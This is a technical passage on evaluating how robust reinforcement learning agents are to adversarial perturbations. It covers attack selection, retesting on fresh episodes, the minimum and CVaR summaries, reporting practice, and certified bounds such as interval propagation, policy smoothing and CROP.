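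Comparing different types of attack is also useful, because one type alone can make a vulnerable agent look nearly invulnerable. On the continuous grid, a ten-step gradient attack lowered the ordinary agent's average return only from 4.08 to 4.06, while an attacker trained by reinforcement learning lowered it to −18.

Carlini and colleagues recommend two further checks for image classifiers that also apply to reinforcement learning agents. An iterative attack should do at least as much harm as a single-step one, and an attack with a very large budget should make the model fail. Both checks are needed for the results in Mohan and colleagues' benchmark. There, a deep Q-network that lands a simulated spacecraft scored 0.79 under single-step FGSM and 0.85 under ten-step PGD. PGD did less damage despite using more computation, which suggests that its settings were poorly chosen or that the loss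 it optimizes is a poor proxy for the return.

One of the benchmark's driving agents scores exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every filter. The agent may be robust, but this result would also occur if it ignored its observations or if the attacks never reached it. Feeding it observations from unrelated moments would test for these two problems. If its score still doesn't change, at least one of them is present.

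A benchmark should contain only agents that do the task well, because weak agents can get misleading scores. The spacecraft agent trained with PPO scored up to 1.9 under attack, apparently doing better than with no attack, which would score 1. Mohan and colleagues attribute this to the agent being weak, so that small disturbances sometimes help it. The score is also divided by the agent's return without an attack, so a low return magnifies any difference, and one filter gave the same agent a score of about −17.

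RoAd-RL covers 192 combinations of agent, attack and filter, with 600 episodes for each, and a common interface makes the tests easy to repeat. But its three attacks (FGSM, PGD and a method that alters only a few inputs) all treat each step separately. Because it has no learned attackers, its scores can reveal that an agent is weak but are little evidence that one is robust.

Finally, the evaluation must count "no attack" as one of the attackers. An attacker is always allowed to report the true state, so the worst-case return can never exceed the ordinary return. On the small grid, the agent with worst-case training and the worst-case rule was so cautious that it ran out of time in 70 per cent of episodes without an attacker. Its lowest return across 15 attackers that could not see its list of states averaged −496. When Venkatesh and colleagues included episodes with no attack, this figure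 fell to −719.

### Retest the strongest attackers on fresh episodes

A weak search makes an agent look too robust, but random variation between episodes has the opposite effect. Let Ĵᵢ be the average return measured under attacker νᵢ. Even if each average is correct in expectation,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_i \hat{J}_i\Big] \;\le\; \min_i J(\pi \circ \nu_i)$$

because the attacker with the lowest measured return is usually one whose test episodes happened to go badly for the agent. The more attackers there are, the larger this error tends to be.

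Suppose that an agent's true mean return is 2,000 under every attacker, and that single episodes have a standard deviation of 1,000, which is typical of several agents on Walker. An average over 50 episodes then has a standard error of 141. The lowest of 200 such averages will be about 1,610, and the lowest of 2,328 will be about 1,510. Even with 1,000 episodes per attacker, the lowest of 2,328 averages will be about 110 points below the true mean.

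New episodes with new random seeds remove the error, because they had no influence on the choice of attacker. To save computation, the evaluator can work in three rounds:

1. Test every attacker on 50 episodes.
2. Test the 20 that did the most damage on 1,000 new episodes each, and choose the one with the lowest return.
3. Test that attacker on another 1,000 new episodes and report the result.

For 2,328 attackers, this takes about 137,000 episodes, compared with 2.3 million if every attacker gets 1,000. The third round is necessary because choosing the lowest of 20 averages brings back a small part of the error. Taking 20 attackers forward also gives a strong attacker a second chance if its first episodes went unusually well for the agent.

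Andam and colleagues tested every attacker on 1,000 episodes and summarised the returns with the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters and averages the rest. This makes the estimate steadier, but it can hide important failures. If an attacker topples a robot in one episode out of five, all of those falls are in the discarded lowest quarter. The ordinary mean includes them, so it should be the main figure.

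### The minimum and CVaR

The evaluator now has one return per attacker and must decide how to summarise them. For example, two agents might each face ten attackers. Agent P has a return of 100 against one attacker and 2,900 against each of the others, while Agent Q has a return of 1,800 against each of the ten.

CVaR, short for conditional value at risk, averages over the most damaging attackers only. With the n returns in order from lowest to highest, J₍₁₎ to J₍ₙ₎, CVaR at level α is

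$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha} = \frac{1}{\alpha n} \sum_{i=1}^{\alpha n} J_{(i)}$$

when αn is a whole number. At α = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and at α = 1/n it is the minimum.

| Score | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2,620 | 1,800 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 2,340 | 1,800 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Minimum | 100 | 1,800 |

P leads on the first two scores and Q on the last two. If someone who wants the agent to fail can search for attackers as thoroughly as the evaluator did, the minimum matters and Q is the better agent. If that person can only pick one attacker at random, the mean matters and P is better. Between these extremes, the better agent depends on the number of attempts. The chance of finding P's weakness in k random attempts is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, so someone who tries four attackers and keeps the strongest reduces P's expected return to 1,937. With five attempts it drops to 1,753,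 and Q becomes the safer choice.

Andam and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in real agents. Against 432 PA-AD attackers, an agent that failed catastrophically against some of them scored better on both mean and median than an agent that never did. On Walker, Advis had a higher CVaR than SA-Reg for α up to 0.02, which covers roughly the 47 most damaging attackers, and SA-Reg had the higher CVaR for larger α. Andam and colleagues recommend a small α where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one where using the minimum would be too conservative.

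Unlike the minimum, CVaR depends on how many poor attackers the evaluator includes. Suppose ten further attackers learn nothing and leave P at 2,900 and Q at 1,800. CVaR at 0.2 now averages over four attackers instead of two, so P's score rises from 1,500 to 2,200 and overtakes Q's, though neither the agents nor their minimums have changed. Similarly, any CVaR over the 2,328 attackers gives PA-AD more weight than the other two attacks only because PA-AD has more settings to vary. CVaR is therefore useful for comparing agents that faced equivalent sets of attackers, and it indicates how easily an attacker can find a weakness, but it does not estimate the worst-case return.

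CVaR also has a second meaning. Mohan and colleagues list it among measures computed over episodes, where it is the average over the worst episodes under one attacker. A report has to state which meaning applies.

### Comparing training methods

An operator wants to know about one particular agent, while a researcher proposing a defence wants to know what kind of agent the defence tends to produce. Repeated training with the same settings can give very different results.

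Zhang and colleagues addressed this in 2021, in the paper that introduced SA-RL. For each method and task they proceeded as follows:

1. Train 21 agents with identical settings.
2. Attack all of them with random noise, the critic-based attack, the maximal action difference attack and Robust Sarsa.
3. Rank the agents by their lowest return.
4. Take the middle agent, number 11 of 21, and train SA-RL attackers against it.
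5. Report its lowest return across all the attacks.

Reporting the median prevents a researcher from training many agents and publishing the luckiest. It also saves computation, since the researcher runs SA-RL against one agent instead of 21. However, the ranking comes from the weaker attacks, so the median agent under those may not be the median under SA-RL. About half of the agents a developer trains with the method will also be less robust than the published one, so the median result can't replace testing the agent that will be deployed.

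Andam and colleagues trained three agents per method. To choose the training settings for each defence, they discarded agents that performed poorly without an attack, tested the rest against 20 random attackers, and then used the full set of attackers to pick the best of those that remained. They used the same attackers to produce the final scores, which tends to make every defence look somewhat better than it is. Training new attackers against the chosen agents would remove this bias.

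Andam and colleagues also wrote their own versions of all the defences, which matters when comparing their results with earlier ones. These versions are part of advrl, an open-source library of the main defences and attacks for altered observations. They built it because the existing programs were based on one another and contained the same mistakes. In one case, the original program started its search for the largest change of action with random noise, but multiplied that noise by the step size. This made the noise far too small early in training, and the error was carried into later programs. In other cases, the published program trained agents with a different formula from the one in its paper.

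However, new code does not make the comparison neutral. Andam and colleagues trained every method for 2 million steps, while Zhang and colleagues used 5 million for alternating training on the same three tasks, because learning against an attacker takes longer. The new versions of SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA also leave out the penalty on changes of action that earlier work added. This may partly explain why PA-ATLA keeps a reward of 1,934 on HalfCheetah here but kept 3,840 in Sun and colleagues' tests. The results show that Advis is more robust than these versions after equal training, but not how it would compare with the earlier agents at their best.

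### What to report

Alongside the threat model, a report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and to attack the same agent again.

- The agent: its weights, normalisation statistics, memory, filters and action rule, and whether it samples its actions or always takes the most likely one.
- How the evaluator chose it: the number of agents trained, the rule for picking one, and any attackers that took part in the choice.
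- The ordinary return of the complete agent, and its return under random noise at each budget.
- The search: for each kind of attack, the settings and seeds tried, the training steps, the total computing time, and what the attacker could see of the agent's defence.
- The lowest return under each kind of attack at each budget, because the overall minimum does not show whether several methods agree.
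- The strongest attacker's return on fresh episodes, with the number of episodes and the standard error.
- The returns under all the attackers, from which readers can calculate CVaR at any level.
- Attackers that failed to learn, and any result that violates a logical limit, such as a higher best-attack return at a larger budget.
- Files: the agent, the strongest attackers, the random seeds and the return of every episode. The advrl library saves the seeds, settings and episode returns automatically.

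## Guarantees that hold against every allowed attacker

When every attack on an agent fails, the agent may be robust, or the search may have missed the attacker that matters. A certificate can sometimes tell these cases apart. It is a proved lower bound on the agent's return against every allowed attacker, including those nobody has found. With J_cert for the certificate and J_best for the best-attack return,

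$$J_{\text{cert}} \;\le\; J_{\text{wc}}(\pi) \;\le\; J_{\text{best}}$$

The gap between the certificate and the agent's return under the best known attack measures the evaluator's uncertainty about the worst case. Suppose the best known attack leaves a Hopper agent with a return of 2,400. If the certificate is 2,300, no allowed attacker can lower the return by more than another 100 points. If the certificate is 200, either the attack is weak or the proof is loose, and the evaluator cannot tell which from these two numbers.

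### From a shift in actions to a loss in return

Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper bounds the loss by how far an attacker can shift the agent's action probabilities. It measures the shift by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. Let D be the largest such shift over all states and all allowed observations, and R_max the largest reward in absolute value. The strongest attacker then lowers the value of any state by at most

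$$2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\, R_{\max}\, D$$

With γ = 0.99 the fraction is 0.99/0.0001 = 9,900, so the factor in front of D is 19,802 R_max. A shift of 0.01 then gives a bound of about 198 R_max. But every value lies between −100 R_max and 100 R_max, so even an attacker with complete control could cause a loss of at most 200 R_max. The theorem therefore rules out only the top 1 per cent of possible losses. If rewards are never negative, it rules out none, because the largest possible loss is 100 R_max, which is already below the bound.

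Limiting the shift to 0.01 is a strict requirement. For an agent that draws one torque from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, no allowed observation in any state may move the mean by more than 2.5 per cent of the standard deviation. For a deterministic agent, D is 0 if no allowed observation ever changes its action and 1 otherwise.

A better derivation would not tighten the bound much. Consider a task where the agent earns R_max at every step until its first wrong action, then loses R_max at that step and every later one. An agent that never errs on its own has a value of 100 R_max. If an attacker makes it err with probability 0.01 per step, it has a 63 per cent chance of erring within 100 steps, and its value falls to about −0.5 R_max. A bound that uses only D, γ and R_max must cover tasks like this one, so it cannot guarantee a loss below 100.5 R_max.

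The theorem is more informative over short horizons. With γ = 0.9, the same shift gives a bound of 1.8 R_max out of a possible 20 R_max. In general, the bound stops being useful once D reaches about 1 − γ. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem mainly to justify SA-PPO's penalty on changes of action.

### Bounding what a network can output

To certify an agent against false observations, an evaluator needs to know which actions the agent's network can produce for the observations in B(s). Interval bound propagation passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 and replaces negative results with zero. At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2 it outputs 1.4. If the attacker can shift each input by up to 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the output lies between 0.9 and 1.9. The next layer takes these ranges as its inputs, and so on up to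 the actions. This proves, for one state and one ε, that the network's true output stays within the final range.

The ranges are usually too wide, because the method treats units as if they could reach their extremes independently. If two units both output x₁ and a third subtracts one from the other, the true result is always zero, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. CROWN, the other well-known method Andam and colleagues name, avoids this error by bounding units with linear functions of the network's input. A network can also be built so that its outputs change only at a limited rate as its input changes. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 design of this kind for agents with a fixed list of actions.

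Certifying single actions is not enough to certify a score. The proof mentioned earlier covers more than 98 per cent of BankHeist frames, but in the remaining frames an attacker might change the action, and the agent may then reach frames that nobody has checked. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that one uncertified step can make such a certificate useless for certifying the total reward.

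### WocaR-RL's worst-case value

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, extend the network bounds over time. Their method is WocaR-RL, whose agents appeared in earlier comparisons. Let 𝒜_adv(s) be the set of actions that some allowed observation makes the frozen agent take. The worst-case action value then satisfies

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s', a')\Big]$$

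This is the same as the optimal attacker's equation, except that the attacker picks from the reachable actions instead of the allowed observations. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly converges to the exact worst-case value.

Nobody can list 𝒜_adv exactly for a large network, so Liang and colleagues replace it with the larger set that the network bounds allow. The minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, so solving the problem exactly with this set gives a valid lower bound, though it may be loose. If the agent's reachable actions are worth 8 and 6 and the bounds also allow an action worth 3, the calculation uses 3 instead of 6. For Hopper, the bounds give a box of torques, including combinations that no single observation would produce, and the error can build up over the episode.

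On real tasks, however, WocaR-RL trains a second network to approximate the exact solution from recorded experience, and searches for the worst torques with 50 gradient steps, which can miss the minimum. The resulting estimate may be too high or too low. It is also on a different scale from the returns, because training rescales the rewards. On Walker and Ant, the comparison shows only that the estimate follows the same trend as the return under PA-AD.

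Training with the estimate is relatively fast. WocaR-RL's deep Q-networks took about 18 hours to train on 6 million frames, compared with 35 hours for networks trained with the equivalent of SA-PPO's penalty. But the evidence for their robustness still comes from attacks. On BankHeist, with a budget of three grey levels, the WocaR agent scored 1,220 without an attack, 1,214 under ten-step PGD and 754 under PA-AD. The PGD result alone would have suggested almost perfect robustness, but the PA-AD result means that, sampling error aside, no valid certificate for this agent could exceed 754. On HalfCheetah, Andam and colleagues' larger search later reduced a WocaR agent's return to below zero. Their defence, Advis, starts from the same kind of network bounds but only estimates the worst-case return, so it doesn't provide a certificate either.

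### When the attacker changes the action

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, study an attacker that adds a disturbance δ to the action itself, with no component larger than ε. Their equation is

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(s')}\, Q(s', a' + \delta)\Big]$$

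They prove that, for any ε, repeated application converges to the frozen agent's exact value under its strongest attacker. This problem is simpler than the one with false observations because the reachable actions form a box of known size around the agent's own action, so there is no need to bound the network's output.

The minimum is outside the average over the agent's random choice, so the attacker must choose δ before the agent draws its action. The theorem does not cover an attacker that sees the drawn torque first, which could fit δ to that torque and might do more harm. The two attackers are equally strong against a deterministic agent. The versions for neural networks, built on PPO and on TD3, another algorithm for continuous actions, again learn Q from experience and search for δ by gradient descent, so their worst-case values are estimates.

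### Guarantees from added noise

Kumar, Levine and Feizi obtain a certificate that needs no information about the network's weights. Their agent adds fresh normal noise with standard deviation σ to every new observation before it acts. This is randomised smoothing, applied to the whole episode. The attacker may divide its changes δ_t among the steps as it likes, as long as

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \;\le\; B$$

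If the agent achieves some outcome, such as winning a round, with probability p when no attacker is present, then under any attacker within this limit it achieves it with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An agent that normally wins 95 per cent of rounds is certain to win at least 74 per cent when B = σ, and 36 per cent when B = 2σ.

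The difficult part of the proof is covering adaptive attackers, which can watch how the agent reacts to early noise and choose their later changes accordingly. Kumar and colleagues prove that the bound for an attacker that spends all of B on one number in the first observation also holds for every adaptive attacker. They also construct a one-step game in which the agent does exactly as badly as the bound allows, so a tighter bound would need assumptions about the agent or the task.

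Certifying an average score means applying the formula to the probability of reaching each possible score and adding up the results. These probabilities are estimated from 10,000 episodes, so the certificate holds with 95 per cent confidence. The number of episodes also limits the strength of the guarantee, because even 10,000 wins out of 10,000 establish only that p is at least 99.97 per cent, which guarantees about a 50 per cent chance of winning at B = 3.4σ.

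In CartPole and a one-point version of Pong, the smoothed agent's certified score was higher than an ordinary agent's score under an actual attack. When attacked, the smoothed agent scored well above its own certificate, and Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificate was loose or their attack was weak. The attack may have been weak because it optimises the agent's average response over 128 noise samples, while the agent acts on a single sample that the attacker can't predict.

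In full games of Pong, the certified score was lower than the ordinary agent's score under attack. The formula allows one perturbation to affect all future rewards, but in Pong each point is almost a new game. If spoiling one point takes a perturbation with a 2-norm of 1, spoiling 21 points takes a total 2-norm of √21, or about 4.6. Certifying against this larger perturbation requires more noise, but the agent does not tolerate more noise just because the game is longer.

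The same problem affects the usual budgets for robots. An attacker that shifts all eleven of Hopper's inputs by 0.075 for 1,000 steps uses a total of

$$0.075 \times \sqrt{11 \times 1000} \approx 7.9$$

To make B/σ equal to 1, the agent would have to add noise almost eight times as large as each input's normal variation, and would get almost no information from its sensors. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the approach to other norms and also finds that more noise improves robustness until it starts to lower the reward. The paper keeps the assumption that the attacker alters each frame only once, when it first appears.

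### Searching every reachable course of play

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies deep Q-networks against attacks with a 2-norm budget of ε per step. Two of its certificates appear below beside Kumar and colleagues' policy smoothing.

| | Policy smoothing | CROP, percentile bound | CROP, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bounds | average return | median return | return from one fixed start |
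| Covers attackers that adapt | yes | no | yes |
| Noise samples per decision | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Computing time | about an hour for one-point Pong | mostly under 3 hours | a few hours to 5 days |

To compute the percentile bound, Wu and colleagues run the noisy agent 10,000 times without an attacker. Over 500 steps with ε = 0.1σ, the certified median is the score that only 1.3 per cent of those runs fall below. Their proof assumes the attacker fixes its perturbations in advance. Kumar and colleagues' theorem also covers adaptive attackers, and setting B = ε√H for H steps gives the same formula, so the bound holds against them too.

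The tree search certifies a different agent, one that averages its action values over many noisy copies of each observation. It works as follows:

1. In the current state, compute the averaged value of every action and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Use the gaps between these values to find which actions an attacker with budget ε might cause. With σ = 1 and values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, the second action requires an ε of at least 0.26 and the third at least 0.68.
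3. Follow each possible action to its next state and repeat until the time limit.
4. Take the lowest return on any branch as the certificate.

The search requires a deterministic environment, and its computation can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Two possible actions at each of 20 steps produce about a million branches. Wu and colleagues therefore searched 200 steps of the Atari games and only 10 steps of CartPole and a driving task. The certified agent is also slow, because it evaluates the network 10,000 times for each decision. This took 2 to 9 seconds, while an Atari agent has to act every 67 milliseconds.

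With this search, the certified return equalled the return under a ten-step PGD attack over a wide range of budgets. PGD takes several gradient steps on each observation but does not plan for later ones. Where the two returns match, though, no allowed attacker could lower the return further in that episode. In the driving task with large amounts of noise, clear gaps remained between the certified and attacked returns of two defended agents. Some agents with the same score under attack had very different certified returns, so the attack could not have ranked them reliably.

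The best amount of noise, σ, depends on the attacker's budget, ε. In Freeway, an agent trained with RADIAL had a certified return of 2 at ε = 1.2 with σ = 0.75, but only 1 with σ = 1. An operator has to run the agent with the same σ that the evaluator used to certify it.

Each state's check holds with 95 per cent confidence, and Wu and colleagues give the confidence of the whole certificate as 0.95ᴺ, where N is the number of states in which the attacker could act. With N = 14, this is below 50 per cent. They expect N to be small, but an evaluator who doesn't want to rely on this can demand 99.99 per cent confidence at each state, which keeps the total above 95 per cent for up to about 500 states. This makes the error margins on the action values only about 75 per cent wider.

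### Guarantees that depend on the task

Li and colleagues look for conditions under which an agent can be robust without losing any return. If every allowed false observation belongs to a state with the same best action as the true state, the ordinary optimal policy still acts correctly and keeps its full return. They argue that exceptions to this condition are negligible in complex tasks. The grid world described earlier does not meet it, because some neighbouring cells there need different moves. The result also applies only to the exact optimal policy. A trained network may change its action where the optimal policy would not, so the evaluator still has to attack or certify the network.
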